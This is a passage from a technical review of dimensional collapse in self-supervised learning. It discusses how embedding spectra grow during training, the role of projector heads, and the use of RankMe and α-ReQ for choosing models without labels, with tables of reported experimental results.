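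To see how the effective dimension changes over a whole run, suppose the embedding has 128 coordinates, γₖ = 1/k, and every mode again starts at a stretch of 0.001.

| Time t | Modes past one half | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 36 | 17 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 45 | 48 |
| 300 | 128 | 127 |

The participation ratio drops from 18 to 1 early in training, although no eigenvalue has shrunk. The ratio depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, so it falls when the first mode grows much faster than the others. Comparing only the networks at t = 0 and t = 10 would suggest that training had removed most of the dimensions, but by t = 300 the embeddings use nearly all 128.

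The eigenvalues also fall into two groups with few in between. At t = 100, the first 36 are above 0.99 and all after the 60th are below 0.01. On a logarithmic plot this is a plateau followed by a drop, the same shape that Garrido and colleagues found in collapsed embeddings. A single spectrum therefore cannot distinguish modes that training has suppressed from modes that it has not yet reached. Spectra from several points in training can distinguish them, because the edge of the plateau moves to the right if training is still learning new modes. Jing and colleagues' SimCLR run lasted 100 epochs, so some of its near-zero singular values may belong to modes that training had not yet reached.

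A flat loss curve is weak evidence that training has finished, because in this model the loss also stays nearly constant until the network learns the next mode.

### Steps in real networks

Imbue first tested the formula by training a linear model on a small sample of CIFAR-10, and the steps occurred close to the predicted times. The theory also extends to very wide nonlinear networks, whose outputs depend almost linearly on their weights during training. In these networks, the modes are functions of the image determined by the network's architecture, rather than directions in pixel space.

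In the main experiments, Imbue trained ordinary ResNet-50 encoders on STL-10, a collection of small photographs, with standard augmentations. The training methods were Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg, which uses no negatives and penalises low variance and correlated coordinates. With all three, the loss fell in steps, and at each step one new eigenvalue of the embeddings' covariance matrix rose from near zero. The embeddings started almost at a single point, then spread along a line, then over a two-dimensional surface, and so on.

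The SimCLR result matters most here because the formula does not cover it. InfoNCE has no target matrix that stops each eigenvalue at 1. In Jing and colleagues' equations for InfoNCE, strong singular values outgrow weak ones and have no such limit while X stays fixed. The experiment suggests that in a real SimCLR network, growth in the strong directions slows early enough for weaker directions to grow after them.

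Imbue made the steps easier to see by using smaller initial weights than usual and a small learning rate. The growth curve explains why smaller initial weights help. Suppose two modes start at the same eigenvalue, and their steps count as separate if the first mode passes 90% of its final size before the second passes 10%. The first mode's γ must then be at least 1.38 times the second's if the starting eigenvalue is one millionth, and at least 2.83 times if it is 0.01. With ordinary initial weights, many modes therefore grow at once and the steps blur together, though the stronger modes still come first. The clear steps are good evidence about the order in which networks learn, but weaker evidence about how much a normal training run leaves unfinished.

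These staircases are in the embeddings. *Far from the Crowd* (2026) gives evidence of gradual growth in the encoder's output. It trained MoCo v2, another contrastive method, on satellite images and tracked the effective rank of the representations. Two ways of ordering the training images both kept the rank well above that of ordinary training. With images ordered by how well they compress, the rank rose almost steadily to the end, so longer training might have raised it further. With images ordered by geographic isolation, it rose early and then levelled off. Effective rank is a single summary number, so it cannot show whether the growth came in steps.

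Imbue also suggests that late modes are why self-supervised training takes so long, and that an optimiser could speed it up by concentrating the gradient on the weak directions. This would help only if the late modes are useful for later tasks, which Imbue leaves open. The first few modes sometimes correspond to simple properties such as the average colour of the image, so an early mode is not necessarily informative.

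### Does training preserve the initial dimension?

The linear model agrees with Zhang and colleagues about directions that are exactly constant, although they conclude from their argument about these directions that contrastive training leaves the effective dimension of the joint image–text space unchanged, which seems to contradict the analysis above. Every column of −4(C − I)WΓ is a combination of the columns of W, so the embeddings cannot leave the directions that W already covers, and an eigenvalue that starts at exactly zero stays there.

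However, a random matrix gives almost every direction a small share of the variance, and training can greatly amplify that share, as it does for the mode that starts at 10⁻⁷. A direction can therefore count as constant under the 99% threshold and still become one of the main directions later.

Zhang and colleagues tested their result on artificial vectors optimized directly, while Imbue trained whole networks from small random weights on two views of the same image. Imbue's SimCLR runs show that a contrastive loss does not always preserve the initial dimension, but they do not show that CLIP, which has two encoders and ordinary initial weights, gains dimensions in the same way.

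### Modes that stay small

In some models, the weak modes remain weak even after training converges. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) studied word2vec, a contrastive method for text that gives each word a vector. Training aligns the vectors of words that occur near each other and separates those of randomly chosen words. Karkada and colleagues replaced the loss with an approximation valid for small vectors. With suitable weights on the word pairs, training then fits the inner products of the vectors to a fixed matrix, which records how far each pair's frequency departs from chance.

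Here too the network learns one mode at a time. If mₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of that matrix, the variance along mode k grows from its starting value v to mₖ in a time of about

$$\frac{1}{m_k}\,\ln\frac{m_k}{v}$$

With v = 10⁻⁶, a mode with m = 1 takes about 13.8 units of time and one with m = 0.1 takes about 115. The second mode levels off at 0.1 instead of 1, so the two final variances give a participation ratio of only 1.2. More training would not raise it, because the loss is lowest when the variances are unequal. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the approximate model gained dimensions much as word2vec did, and the strongest modes corresponded to recognisable topics.

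Some modes may never appear. In *PEIRA*, Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026) analysed joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn without negatives by predicting one view's embedding from the other's. They allow the encoders to be any functions and penalise large embeddings and predictor weights with strength η. A mode whose correlation between the two views is c can survive only if c² ≥ 4η. At η = 0.01, any mode with a correlation below 0.2 is absent from the final embeddings, no matter how long training lasts.

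The penalty sets only an upper limit on the number of modes. Arbel and colleagues prove that a state with only the first r modes learned is also stable, for any r, including r = 0 (complete collapse). Training can therefore settle at a lower dimension than the penalty allows. Their alternative loss, PEIRA, removes these extra stable states. In small experiments by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, one run that combined prediction with an explicit penalty on collapse also settled at a low effective rank. The penalty's gradient was apparently too weak to oppose the pull between positive pairs.

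### Drive and decay

Calculating before training which modes can grow is a direct way to tell modes that are learned late from those that are never learned. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) do this for JEPAs in *Drive vs. Decay*. Their model has a linear encoder that receives a partly masked input, a predictor matrix, and a second encoder that supplies the prediction targets and slowly follows the first. They analyse the model near complete collapse, where all encoder weights are zero.

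Near that point, each mode feels a drive, from the agreement between the masked and full inputs, and a decay of strength b, from the size of the predictor and of the masked inputs. Let μ be the drive divided by the decay, and β the speed at which the second encoder follows the first. The mode then grows or shrinks as e^(rt), where r solves

$$r^2 + (\beta + b)\,r + \beta b\,(1-\mu) = 0$$

One solution is positive exactly when μ > 1, so changing β affects how fast modes grow but not which ones grow. With b = 1 and β = 0.1, a mode with μ = 2 grows at a rate of 0.084 and takes about 82 units of time to grow a thousandfold. At μ = 1.1, the rate is 0.009 and the same growth takes about 766 units. At μ = 0.9, the mode shrinks. A mode that grows late and one that never grows may therefore differ only slightly in μ, and both are close to zero early in training.

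The number of modes with μ > 1 limits the rank that can emerge from collapse. De Melo Costa and colleagues compared this number with the final effective rank (as defined by RankMe) in hundreds of small JEPAs trained on tabular data. The correlation was 0.91 on each of two datasets and 0.62 on a third, where the strongest modes were nearly equal in strength and hard to tell apart.

They also trained T-JEPA, a published transformer version, with several values for the predictor's initial scale and for the share of the input left visible. All groups of runs started at a similar effective rank, between about 6.6 and 7.7.

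| Initial predictor scale | Visible share of input | Rank at start | Rank at end | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 7.7 | 17.1 | 0.673 |
| Low | High | 7.4 | 27.5 | 0.725 |
| Medium | High | 6.9 | 4.9 | 0.464 |

The starting rank did not determine the final rank. The theory predicts the effect of the predictor's scale, since multiplying the predictor by a number divides μ by that number. A low loss did not indicate success. In the linear variants, some of the lowest final losses came with an effective rank of about 4, because a collapsed network's outputs are easy to predict.

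The evidence for images is weaker. De Melo Costa and colleagues designed a predictor that starts close to the identity matrix, which should keep the decay small. In short ImageNet runs with I-JEPA, the image version of the method, it raised the effective rank from 107 to 189 and linear-probe accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7%. An explicit penalty on collapse gave nearly the same rank, 186, but only 29.2% accuracy, so the rank does not account for the whole gain. The estimated ratios at initialisation also did not distinguish the new predictor from the standard one. The new predictor's advantage in drive appeared only after a few steps of training the predictor alone.

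These runs lasted 30 epochs. When De Melo Costa and colleagues trained for 90 epochs instead, the new predictor's lead in accuracy shrank. This would be expected if the standard network had been slow to learn some dimensions rather than permanently collapsed, although the gap could have narrowed for other reasons.

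## The projector: which layer collapses

SimCLR trains the encoder and the projector together, but later tasks use only the encoder. Collapse in the projector's output therefore matters only if it also reaches the encoder's representation. Jing and colleagues compared the two layers on ImageNet. In the SimCLR run described earlier, several of the 128 singular values of the embeddings fell to nearly zero. The singular values of the 2,048-dimensional representations showed no comparable drop when the network was trained with a projector, but they did when it was trained without one. Researchers disagree about whether the projector prevents collapse, delays it or absorbs it.

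### One network, two spectra

The simplest projector is a single matrix W with 128 rows and 2,048 columns, which maps a representation h to an embedding z = Wh. The embeddings then vary along at most 128 directions, even if the representations vary along more. At least 1,920 directions of the representation space have no effect on z, so the loss does not directly constrain the variance along them.

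An extra layer concentrates variance even when it discards nothing. In the two-layer linear example from the discussion of implicit regularisation, each 16 × 16 matrix ends with eight singular values of 1.0 and eight of 0.115. If the first matrix is the encoder and the second is the projector, the representation passes through one matrix and the embedding through both, so the ratio between strong and weak variances in the embedding is the square of the ratio in the representation.

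| | Representation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of strong to weak variance | 76 | 5,776 |
| Threshold dimension, 99% | 10 | 8 |
| RankMe | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Manna and colleagues warn against ranking the encoder's output h and the projector's output z by effective dimension, because the two layers differ in nominal dimension and in purpose. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe on the projector's output and use it to compare different runs at that same layer.

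A linear projector may protect the encoder only temporarily. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, argues that weight decay slowly shrinks any part of the representation that does not affect the loss. With endless training, the rank of h would fall to at most the rank of W. The proof assumes that shrinking the encoder's weights shrinks exactly those parts of its output. But Jing and colleagues saw no collapse in the representations after 100 epochs with a linear projector, and Cosentino and colleagues' encoder also kept its rank behind a narrower linear projector. Both studies measured numerical rank, which could miss a slow decline.

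### Accuracy with and without a projector

Jing and colleagues trained four networks with the same ResNet-50 encoder on ImageNet for 100 epochs each and tested the representations with a linear probe.

| Method | Projector | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Two-layer nonlinear | 66.5% |
| SimCLR | One-layer linear | 61.1% |
| SimCLR | None | 51.5% |
| DirectCLR | None | 62.7% |

Chen and colleagues had found the same order among SimCLR variants. A nonlinear projector beat a linear one by about 3 points and no projector by more than 10, and the projector's output dimension made little difference.

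The collapsed representation is also the least accurate. Without a projector, the loss acts directly on h, so h tends to lose information about whatever differs between the two views, as z does in ordinary SimCLR. Either this missing information or the missing dimensions could explain the 15-point accuracy gap.

### How DirectCLR works

DirectCLR takes the first d₀ coordinates of the 2,048-dimensional representation, rescales this slice to length 1 and applies InfoNCE to it. The loss does not use the remaining coordinates, but the linear probe uses all 2,048.

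The remaining coordinates still learn because of the residual connection in the encoder's last block. Leaving out the final activation and the averaging over image positions, the block computes h = u + F(u), where u also has 2,048 channels and F is a small stack of convolutions. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, the gradient with respect to u is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = g + J_F(u)^T g$$

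where J_F is the matrix of derivatives of F. The vector g is zero outside the first d₀ coordinates, but multiplying it by J_Fᵀ mixes the channels, so every channel of u receives a gradient. On the way forward, the residual connection copies u into h, including the coordinates that the loss ignores.

With DirectCLR, a probe trained on the slice alone reached 47.9%, against 62.7% for the whole vector. When Jing and colleagues picked a new random set of d₀ coordinates at every step, accuracy fell to 43.0%. They attribute this to the alignment of adjacent layers, which they say needs a fixed slice. Another possible reason is that random picks eventually bring every coordinate into the loss. Accuracy also drops when d₀ is very small, because little gradient reaches the encoder. As d₀ approaches 2,048, DirectCLR turns into SimCLR without a projector.

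The last block therefore acts as a nonlinear projector whose output is the slice, as Jing and colleagues note, so DirectCLR does not close the gap that their theory leaves on nonlinear projectors. DirectCLR is good evidence that the projector need not be a separate network, but not that a network can do without a projector.

Chaudhry proposes that the curvature of a projector with smooth activation functions can make complete collapse unstable, so that gradient descent moves away from it. The argument does not cover the ReLU projector in SimCLR, because ReLU is piecewise linear and lacks this curvature. It also concerns complete rather than dimensional collapse, and the experiments used a loss without negative pairs. Small ResNets that started close to collapse escaped with smooth activations. With ReLU they stayed near collapse unless Chaudhry added batch normalisation or raised the learning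 rate. With a small vision transformer as the encoder, no projector escaped within 20 epochs.

### Diagonal and low-rank projectors

Jing and colleagues derived two predictions about linear projectors from their theory of alignment. A diagonal projector should work as well as a full matrix, because the encoder's last layer can learn any rotation the projector needs. Training should also make the projector low-rank, so it could be fixed at low rank from the start.

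| Linear projector | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Orthogonal, trained | 52.2% |
| Full matrix, trained | 61.1% |
| Diagonal, trained | 60.2% |
| Low-rank, fixed | 62.3% |
| Low-rank and diagonal, fixed (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |

An orthogonal matrix has singular values that all equal 1. It preserves lengths and angles, so it leaves the cosine similarities and the loss unchanged, and it added less than a point of accuracy. The fixed low-rank projector has d₀ singular values of 1, and the rest are 0. Although it is never trained, it slightly outperformed the trained matrix.

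These results suggest that a linear projector helps by keeping some directions out of the loss. If so, low effective dimension at the embedding is part of the design. The best linear variant has it from the first step. The table gives a single figure per set-up, so the differences of one or two points between the last four rows may be noise, but the gap of about ten points between them and the first two rows is too large to be noise.

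### The layer that feeds the loss

Manna and colleagues asked why the encoder's last layer cannot act as the projector when there is no separate one. They trained SimCLR for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) and plotted the spectra of the encoder's last two layers.

Without a projector, the encoder's last layer collapsed on all three datasets. With a projector, that layer had many more large singular values, and the small singular values appeared in the projector's last layer instead. The spectrum of the encoder's second-to-last layer was nearly the same with and without a projector. Manna and colleagues conclude that rank falls mainly in the layer that feeds the loss, so the projector moves the collapse out of the representation but does not remove it. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) similarly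 treats the output of a network without a projector as equivalent to a projector's output.

The evidence is plotted spectra, and Manna and colleagues describe the values at the projector's last layer as low in magnitude. A uniformly low spectrum would not be a collapse, however, because the effective dimension depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues.

They also trace collapse to the weights of the last layer. Let the layer compute h = Wx, let Σ be the covariance matrix of its inputs, and let p be a principal direction of its outputs. The variance along p is

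$$\lambda = (W^T p)^T\, \Sigma\, (W^T p)$$

If the inputs vary in every direction, λ is zero only when Wᵀp is zero. In the networks trained without a projector, some channels of the last layer did have weights close to zero. But the proof covers only exact collapse (λ = 0). In real networks, some input variances are close to zero, so the inputs can also cause a small λ.

### The dispute over earlier layers

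Saheb Pasand, Moravej and colleagues (2024), in *WERank*, start from the opposite end of the network. They argue that low rank in an early layer spreads to deeper ones, so a remedy applied at the output comes too late. Their regulariser, WERank, adds a penalty for every layer to the loss:

$$L_{reg} = \sum_l \alpha_l\, \lVert W_l^T W_l - I \rVert_F$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries, and α sets the strength. The penalty pulls all singular values of each weight matrix towards 1, which opposes the tendency of strong directions to outgrow weak ones. In a two-layer linear network, it prevented the weight collapse that remained under a whitening loss on the output. It helped less as augmentation grew stronger.

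Saheb Pasand and colleagues tested WERank on only one kind of real data, graphs, using a method without negative pairs. Accuracy rose by 0.13 to 0.97 points on four small datasets, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation across runs.

Manna and colleagues object that a collapsed output does not imply low rank in earlier weights, because the way two layers line up can be enough to cause the collapse. For example, suppose the inputs to the last layer have variances of 1 and 0.01 along two directions, and the last weight matrix has full rank, with singular values of 1 and 0.1. If the matrix applies its larger singular value to the stronger direction, the output variances are 1 and 0.0001, so nearly all the variance lies along one line. If it applies the larger value to the weaker direction, both output variances are 0.01.

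The premise of WERank, by Saheb Pasand and colleagues, is that low rank in early layers leads to low rank in later ones. This is always true in a linear network, because no layer can restore a direction that an earlier one has removed. Manna and colleagues say the example refutes this premise, but it shows only that a collapsed output does not imply faulty early layers, which is compatible with the premise. The plots are more useful evidence, since they show that removing the projector changes the last layer but has little effect on earlier ones.

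Manna and colleagues also argue that WERank restricts the network too much. Orthogonal weights stretch all directions equally, whereas a useful representation may need to stretch some more than others. Applying the penalty to one layer also takes less computation.

### Regularising only the last layer

Their alternative adds the penalty only for the layer whose output enters the loss:

$$L = L_{InfoNCE} + \alpha\, \lVert W W^T - I \rVert_F^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

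If WWᵀ equals the identity exactly, every output variance is at least as large as the smallest input variance, so the layer cannot cause collapse by itself. It can still pass on weak directions from its input. The next table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy in per cent.

| Training set | Projector | No penalty | WERank, every layer | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 86.1 | 86.5 | 86.3 |
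| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 56.3 | 56.8 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 84.5 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.1 |
| ImageNet100 | No | 45.82 | 44.68 | 46.82 |

The last-layer penalty did better than WERank in four of the five rows, and WERank did better on CIFAR-10 with a projector. The gains over no penalty range from 0.2 to 1.2 points. Some of these gains could be due to chance, since the tables don't include the spread across runs.

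Without a projector, the last-layer penalty raised the singular values of the representation across all dimensions on both CIFAR datasets. But it recovered only 0.3 of the 3.5 points lost without a projector on CIFAR-100, and 0.6 of 1.6 on CIFAR-10. The orthogonal projector of Jing and colleagues also gained less than a point. Most of the projector's benefit in these experiments therefore seems to come from something other than a flatter spectrum, although flattening the spectrum further might have recovered more.

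### What the projector absorbs

The projector may help because it makes two views look alike, so the layer before it doesn't have to. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest this. A small network could tell images with added noise from clean ones 99.5% of the time from h, the projector's input, but only 59.6% from z, its output, where guessing gives 50%. *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) calls the projector a buffer that protects the features from distortion by the loss, and notes that the layer before it gives better results even when the projector is linear.

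Chaudhry measured this buffering in a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, with rotation among the augmentations. He rotated each image through a full circle and recorded how far its vectors spread. The mean squared spread was 21.85 times smaller after the projector than before it, even though the projector's output had 2,048 coordinates and the representation 512. A linear probe identified the rotation angle with 52.27% accuracy from the representation and 37.55% from the projector's output.

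The figure of 21.85 overstates how selective the projector is. Distances between rotated versions of an image shrank 4.76-fold, but distances between classes also shrank 3.89-fold. Relative to the distances between classes, the distances between rotated versions therefore shrank only 1.22-fold, and the ranges measured before and after the projector overlap. The probe results are stronger evidence because they show that the embedding loses information about rotation.

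The projector does not always reduce dimensions. Chaudhry found that in public models, it flattened the set of altered versions of an image for DINO but expanded it for VICReg. DINO trains one network to match another, while VICReg's loss penalizes low variance in any direction. A VICReg embedding can therefore look less collapsed than the representation it is computed from.

*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives a related account, in which the projector filters out information the contrastive task does not need. Manna and colleagues consider this account incomplete. They imposed a bottleneck without a projector by setting some of the encoder's 512 output coordinates to zero during training. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 49.4% with 200 active coordinates and 52.5% with 480, no better than the 52.8% of ordinary training without a projector. But their bottleneck is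 in the representation h itself, whereas a projector's bottleneck comes after h and leaves it intact. The experiment shows that collapsing h on purpose does not help, but it is weak evidence against the idea that a bottleneck in z helps.

### Ten dog breeds for 20,000 epochs

The main evidence that the projector only delays collapse comes from a 20,000-epoch training run in *Rethinking Positive Pairs in Contrastive Learning* (2025). Wu, Atito and colleagues trained SimCLR with its nonlinear projector on about 12,000 ImageNet photographs of ten dog breeds. After about 3,000 epochs, the network's nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall, and the singular values fell too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the projector can delay dimensional collapse but not prevent it entirely. Their own method, SimLAP, which uses class labels and allows two images from different classes to form a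 positive pair, kept improving to the end.

The result is a reason not to assume that a projector makes long training safe, but it has other possible explanations. By epoch 3,000 the network had processed about 36 million images, fewer than the roughly 128 million in a 100-epoch run on all of ImageNet. Chen and colleagues found that longer training on ImageNet improved SimCLR, and they trained their best models for 1,000 epochs. The decline may therefore come from repeating the same 12,000 or so photographs thousands of times, which could make the network memorise them. Features tuned to ten breeds of dog would also become less useful for CIFAR-10, which includes ships and aeroplanes.

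Lower singular values, as in the plots of Manna and colleagues, are also ambiguous, because shrinking all the vectors would lower them without removing any dimension. The comparison leaves out SimCLR without a projector, so it cannot show whether the projector delayed the decline, or for how long.

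## RankMe: choosing among models without labels

Researchers usually choose a contrastive method's settings, such as the temperature and the learning rate, by training one network per value and keeping the one with the highest linear-probe accuracy, which requires labels. The loss is a poor substitute, since it can improve while accuracy on later tasks falls. Garrido and colleagues propose keeping the network whose embeddings have the highest effective rank. Their results are the strongest evidence that a low effective dimension goes with a poor representation, but their claim is about differences between runs of the same method.

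### Why rank limits a linear probe

Put the embeddings of N images in a matrix Z with one row per image. Put their labels in a matrix Y with one column for each of C classes, where each row has a 1 in the column of the right class and zeros elsewhere. A linear probe with weights W and bias b predicts P = ZW + 1bᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying by W cannot raise the rank, and the bias adds at most one:

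$$\mathrm{rank}(P) \le \min(\mathrm{rank}(Z), \mathrm{rank}(W)) + 1$$

The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 gives the smallest possible squared error when a matrix of limited rank approximates another. It is the sum of the squares of the singular values that the approximation has no room for. If Z has rank R, then

$$\lVert Y - P \rVert^2 \ge \sum_{k=R+2}^{C} \sigma_k(Y)^2$$

Garrido and colleagues start this sum at R + 1, which overlooks the dimension that the bias adds.

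With ten classes of n images each, all ten singular values of Y are √n. If the features have rank 3, the predictions have rank at most 4, so the squared error is at least the sum of the squares of the other six singular values, which is 6n, or 0.6 per image. A probe that ignores the image and gives every class a score of 0.1 has an error of 0.9 per image. Features of rank 9 can bring the error to zero.

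Low rank can force a large squared error without preventing perfect accuracy, however. Suppose a network maps all images of a class to one point, and the points for the ten classes lie evenly around a circle. The features have rank 2, and the best probe has a squared error of 0.7 per image. But it gives the right class a score of 0.30, the two neighbouring classes 0.26 and the others less, so it classifies every image correctly. The margin is thin, so noise in the features would cause mistakes.

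Cover's theorem of 1965 deals with classification directly. Take N points in R dimensions with no special alignment, and give each one of two labels at random. The probability that a flat boundary separates the two labels is

$$2^{\,1-N} \sum_{k=0}^{R} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

For 20 points, the probability that random labels are linearly separable is 0.2% in 3 dimensions, 50% in 9 and 100% in 19. It rises with each added dimension until it reaches 100%. Cover's theorem is a poor guide to the size of this effect on ImageNet, because random labels for its roughly 1.28 million training images would almost never be separable in 2,048 dimensions or fewer, and real labels are far from random.

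From these results, Garrido and colleagues conclude that the best possible training accuracy rises with the rank of the embeddings until the rank passes the number of classes. Adding a dimension to existing features can't lower this accuracy, because a probe can ignore the new dimension. The conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for two separately trained networks, since the one with fewer dimensions may have more useful ones.

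RankMe can change even when the rank does not. Dividing one coordinate by 1,000 lowers RankMe but leaves the rank and the best linear fit unchanged. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) note that a single linear layer can change the spectrum arbitrarily, and that even a random network can have a high effective rank. In favour of RankMe, Garrido and colleagues point out that it also reflects how close the embeddings are to being whitened, and whitening makes a probe easier to train. A probe trained for a limited time may never make full use of a very weak direction.

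### Too few dimensions for a contrastive task

In May 2026, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo proved a harsher limit for contrastive learning itself in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*. They study comparisons of the form "item i is closer to j than to k" and measure an embedding's accuracy as the share of these comparisons it satisfies. Placing the items at random on a line already gives 50% accuracy.

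There is a proof that, for any D of at least 240, an embedding with D dimensions can satisfy some sets of comparisons perfectly, but no embedding with fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions can satisfy them much better than chance. When the accuracy limit is ½ + ε, that fraction is proportional to ε².

In their proof, Arvanitakis and colleagues draw about Dn/240 comparisons among n items and choose each answer at random. When n is much larger than D², D dimensions are very probably enough to satisfy all the comparisons. An embedding with d dimensions has only about nd numbers to adjust. If the number of random comparisons is far above nd/ε², no setting of those numbers can satisfy more than a ½ + ε fraction of them.

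One simulation used 1,000 points on a sphere in up to 1,024 dimensions. A million comparisons were labelled by the true distances, and embeddings of smaller dimension were fitted to them. Accuracy fell towards 50% as the embedding dimension shrank. If an unknown constant in the theorem is set to 1, the predicted accuracy is about 72% when the embedding has 5% of the true dimension, which agreed with the simulation.

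The theorem applies to nominal dimension and to comparisons with no pattern, so it describes a worst case. Real data usually require fewer dimensions. Arvanitakis and colleagues cite experiments on six text encoders and 26 tasks in which randomly removing up to half of the coordinates reduced performance by less than 10%, and performance fell quickly only when about 90% were gone. The theorem also does not carry over directly to dimensional collapse, because a direction with tiny variance can still determine which of two nearly equal distances is smaller.

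### Three assumptions and 110 networks

The argument about linear probes covers training accuracy on embeddings, but users want test accuracy on representations, often on other datasets. To extend the argument, Garrido and colleagues assume that probes do not overfit, that better embeddings come with better representations, and that networks whose embeddings have higher rank on the training images also have higher-rank embeddings on other images.

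They checked these assumptions on 110 networks from five methods: SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO. Each was a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet, with a projector wide enough not to limit the rank. The networks differed in temperature, loss weights, learning rate or weight decay. They computed RankMe from 25,600 images and trained linear probes on ImageNet and ten other datasets. On one of these, Food101, every network scored 75.0%, including one whose embeddings reached only 2.6% on ImageNet. This suggests a fault in the test, so only ten datasets were informative.

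Training and test accuracy were highly correlated across datasets, which supports the assumption about overfitting.

Accuracy on representations also rose with accuracy on embeddings, but by much less. Two DINO networks scored 19.7% and 64.8% on their embeddings but 70.7% and 72.4% on their representations. The smaller gap between representations is what one would expect if the projector absorbs the collapse. Near the top of the accuracy range, the order can also reverse. SimCLR's embeddings were more accurate at a temperature of 0.1 than at 0.2 (56.5% against 54.2%), but its representations were less accurate (67.1% against 68.3%).

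On the assumption about other images, Garrido and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between RankMe on ImageNet and RankMe on other datasets, though the correlation is weaker for Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs. These results combine all the methods. Among SimCLR runs at different temperatures, the correlation breaks down on Stanford Cars.

| Temperature | RankMe, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet | RankMe, Stanford Cars | Accuracy, Stanford Cars |
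|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 123 | 59.5% | 103 | 42.5% |
| 0.07 | 197 | 63.5% | 129 | 45.2% |
| 0.1 | 314 | 67.1% | 112 | 51.5% |
| 0.15 | 299 | 68.5% | 61 | 54.4% |
| 0.2 | 221 | 68.3% | 40 | 55.2% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 67.5% | 26 | 51.9% |
| 0.4 | 72 | 66.4% | 19 | 49.8% |

RankMe works as a selector on ImageNet because it peaks close to the best temperature. But the networks trained at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.3 have nearly the same RankMe and differ by 8 points in accuracy. The network at 0.4 has less than a quarter of the effective rank of the one at 0.1 and is only 0.7 points less accurate. On Stanford Cars, the network with the highest rank is among the least accurate. A low temperature seems to raise the rank on these images by pushing the representations of similar cars apart, which does not help to classify them.

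### Selecting settings by rank

To select a model, researchers vary one setting at a time and train a network for each value. They compute RankMe on the training images and keep the network with the highest RankMe. In a tie, they keep the network at the setting where the rank first reaches its maximum. Computing RankMe takes a couple of minutes per network.

The main alternative to RankMe is α-ReQ (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022), which prefers the network whose spectrum has a power-law exponent α closest to 1. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* gives the reasons for this target. With infinitely many dimensions, a spectrum that falls more slowly than 1/i makes the network respond erratically to small changes in the input. A steep spectrum makes a linear probe slow to train, because the time needed grows as N^α for N training examples. The paper acknowledges that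 the mathematical case for exactly 1 is weaker in finite networks.

The paper's evidence comes from the layers of nine networks trained with ImageNet labels and tested on STL-10. The correlation between α and accuracy was −0.92 among layers with α above 1 and 0.49 among those with α below 1. But later layers were more accurate and had α closer to 1, so depth could account for part of the correlation.

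The next table shows the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of the representations that each procedure selects. The labels column gives the accuracy of the best network according to ImageNet's validation labels.

| Method and setting varied | Labels | RankMe | α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| VICReg, invariance weight | 68.2 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6 | 68.2 | 59.5 |
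| VICReg, weight decay | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 68.3 | 68.3 | 32.3 |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 72.3 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.4 | 72.4 | 66.2 |

Choosing a model with RankMe instead of labels loses 0.4 points of accuracy on average, and choosing with α-ReQ loses 6.5. The largest gap between the two methods, for SimCLR's weight decay, is probably misleading. RankMe was about 300 for all six networks in that comparison, so its choice of the best one was close to luck. The networks' accuracy on iNaturalist-18, a set of photographs of 8,142 species, was also nearly constant, between 38.7% and 39.1%, while their ImageNet accuracy dropped from 68.3% to 32.3%. The networks were probably about equally good, and the strong weight decay may have harmed only the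 ImageNet classifier. Without that row, α-ReQ loses 2.8 points on average, still much more than RankMe.

α-ReQ did slightly better than RankMe when Garrido and colleagues tested the embeddings instead of the representations on the other datasets, although its worst cases were worse. They also plotted α against accuracy for every method except DINO and saw no tendency for accuracy to improve as α approached 1.

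RankMe did worse when the networks were trained on iNaturalist-18 instead of ImageNet. Choosing SimCLR's temperature with RankMe gave 27.1% accuracy, compared with 28.6% using labels and 22.9% using α-ReQ. For VICReg's covariance weight, RankMe gave 36.9% and α-ReQ 25.4%, while the best network reached 37.0%.

Choosing a model is also difficult when labels are scarce. When Garrido and colleagues fine-tuned SimCLR networks on 1% of ImageNet's labels, the best temperature gave 34.6% accuracy, but RankMe's choice gave 30.9%. Choosing by linear probe on all the labels did hardly better, at 31.3%. *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (He and Ozay, 2022) found that the degree of whitening matters most when labels are scarce, so spectra might be especially informative there, but maximising the rank is evidently not enough.

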